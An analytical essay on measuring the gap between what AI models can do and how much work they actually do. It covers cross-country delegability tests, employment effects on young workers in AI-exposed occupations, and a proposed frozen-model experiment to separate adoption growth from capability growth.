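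Before running the ratings, Cristian Espinal Maya and Santiago Jiménez Londoño predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their delegable work implied. They were wrong. Across 101 countries, delegability and Claude use per working-age person had a correlation of 0.86, and the extra lag in middle-income countries was 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.27$).

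It would be easy to conclude from this that there is little overhang, but the test can't show that. It measures each country's gap as

$$\text{gap}_c = \frac{D_c - \bar D}{s_D} - \frac{U_c - \bar U}{s_U}$$

where $D_c$ is the delegable share of work, $U_c$ is Claude use, the bars mark averages over countries, and $s_D$ and $s_U$ are standard deviations. Suppose that three countries have delegable shares of 20%, 35% and 50%, and that people use AI for 1%, 2% and 3% of work. The gap is zero in all three countries, although between 19% and 47% of their work is delegable and not yet delegated. If use were ten times higher everywhere, the gap would still be zero. The test can detect a country that lags behind the others, but not a lag that all countries share.

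The same problem may explain an odd result for low-income countries. They were below high-income countries in both use and delegability, but the gap in use was 0.81 standard deviations smaller than the gap in delegability. Use can't fall below zero, so countries with almost no use can't look very far below average.

Anthropic's models rated the tasks and Anthropic's product supplied the usage data, so some of the agreement could reflect Claude's particular strengths. The correlation with Claude use drops to 0.69 across occupations, where differences between rich and poor countries don't drive the result.

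### Exposure and jobs

Anthropic compared observed exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. At that rate, projected employment growth over the decade would be 4.5 points lower for computer programmers, whose exposure is 75%, than for an occupation with no exposure. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship.

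Government projections are weak support for the measure because they are forecasts, not observed outcomes. Forecasters may have lowered their numbers for programmers in response to widely reported news about AI. Anthropic itself notes that past projections have been barely more accurate than extending old trends.

Anthropic compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who have no observed exposure, and found no significant change in the gap between their unemployment rates since ChatGPT came out. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point. In a workforce of 160 million, that is about 400,000 workers in the most exposed quarter, so fairly large effects could still go unnoticed.

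Young workers are the main exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, with occupations sorted into fifths by their 2023 exposure ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs ($1 - 0.89/1.10$). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

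Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%. Total employment could grow despite the gap among young workers because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and only 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. The missing jobs come to at most about 1% of the total. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a government survey: young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, although this result was barely statistically significant.

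How large the effect is depends heavily on the data and the comparison.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Period | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data, two most exposed fifths against the other three | 2022–2026 | 21 points |
| Payroll data, most exposed fifth against least | 2022–2026 | 18 points |
| The same, allowing for education | 2022–2026 | 9 points |
| Payroll data, most exposed fifth against least | 2022–2024 | 13 points |
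| National survey, most exposed fifth against least | 2022–2024 | 2 points, not significant |

The effects of AI exposure are hard to separate from those of education. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% college graduates, so exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs. If graduates had trouble finding work for a reason unrelated to AI, that trouble would be wrongly attributed to exposure. But AI may also harm graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, and in that case controlling for education would hide part of AI's effect.

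The difference between the payroll data and the national survey is harder to dismiss. ADP's clients include too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to represent the whole country. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

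Other researchers disagree about the cause. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and then declined, but by November 2022 their relative position was about the same as in 2018 and 2019. Young workers' employment in them has kept falling since then, so the end of the boom can't explain the later drop.

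Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method to payroll data as closely as they could, exposure still predicted less junior hiring. Neither result refutes the other, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead, and the two teams defined "junior" differently. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

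The best evidence that AI plays some part is that the declines vary with how people use it. Among young workers, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automated Claude use. Use that assists people was not associated with slower growth for young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. High interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

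Even a precise estimate would be little help in measuring the overhang. An employer can stop hiring junior analysts because AI already does their work, or because the employer expects AI to do it in two years. In the second case, the jobs disappear before AI is used to do the work.

### Predicting where, how much and how soon

The estimates have been most accurate at ranking occupations and tasks. Blinder's scores predicted which occupations would see remote work grow, and the 2023 AI ratings predicted which tasks people would bring to Claude. The 2023 ratings also identified occupations where young workers would later do badly, but they didn't indicate that experienced workers would be spared.

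An accurate ranking doesn't show that the estimated amounts are right. Doubling every exposure rating would leave all the correlations in this section unchanged but make the estimated gap between capability and use much larger. The ratings also can't predict when adoption will happen. The 2023 scores haven't changed, while AI use at work has grown from almost nothing to 5 or 6% of working hours.

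People who make these estimates usually say only that work could change. No employment figure could disprove the claim that 47% of jobs are automatable in principle, for example. Testing a claim about an overhang would require predicting how much of it will close by a certain date without better models.

### Freezing a model

A direct way to test that claim is to keep one model unchanged and see whether people get more out of it over time. In the notation of the first section, the amount of work that AI does is $\sum_i w_i c_i u_i$. For small changes, it grows by about

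$$\sum_i w_i \, c_i \, \Delta u_i \; + \; \sum_i w_i \, u_i \, \Delta c_i$$

The first term is growth from wider use, and the second is growth from better models. They are hard to separate in ordinary data because people also use AI more when models improve. If the model is frozen, $\Delta c_i$ is zero and all the growth must come from wider use of existing capabilities.

The experimenter would have to fix the price and the software around the model too, and follow the same workplaces for two or three years. They would also need to measure how much work gets done, since higher use might just mean more text. A call center would be a good setting because its output is easy to count. Murugan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour in a large call center by 15%. The test would show whether a gain like that keeps growing when nothing about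 the AI changes.

Existing data provide only a partial test of these estimates. Token use at established ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose fourfold, which would be good evidence of an overhang if they had used one unchanged model, but new models or features probably caused much of the rise. Developers who took part in both of METR's trials got better results with AI the second time, but by then they had better tools as well as more experience.

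AI companies could use their own records to better measure how use of a model changes while the model itself stays the same. Many business customers build software on a date-stamped version of a model, which doesn't change before the AI company retires it. Researchers could track how much each customer uses that version, and for which tasks, from the first month to the last. They could also study models with downloadable weights, since a copy on a customer's own computer doesn't change.

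Three things would still distort the results:

- New releases draw people away. Use of the old model falls even if the remaining users are getting better at it, and those who stay are probably unusual. News about a new model can also have the opposite effect and lead more people to try the old one.
- Price cuts make more tasks worth delegating. Use then rises because $v$, whether using the model pays, has gone up, even if nobody has learned anything.
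- Better products change what the same model can do. If a company connects an old model to a customer's files, $c$ rises although the model's weights are identical.

Random assignment would deal with most of this. A company could keep some offices on the frozen model and give others each new release. Suppose that AI does 8% of the work in both groups at the start, and that after two years it does 12% in the frozen offices and 18% in the others. Then 4 of the 10 points in the updated offices would probably have come without any new model, and the other 6 came from better ones. At two points a year, a gap of 22 points would take 11 years to close. (These numbers are invented.)

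The trial would be hard to run. Employees with the old model might use newer ones on their personal accounts or quit the study, much as developers in METR's study withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The result would also be ambiguous if use of the frozen model stopped growing at 8%. The other 22 points might not exist, or they might depend on a change in the law or a new records system that would take longer than two years.
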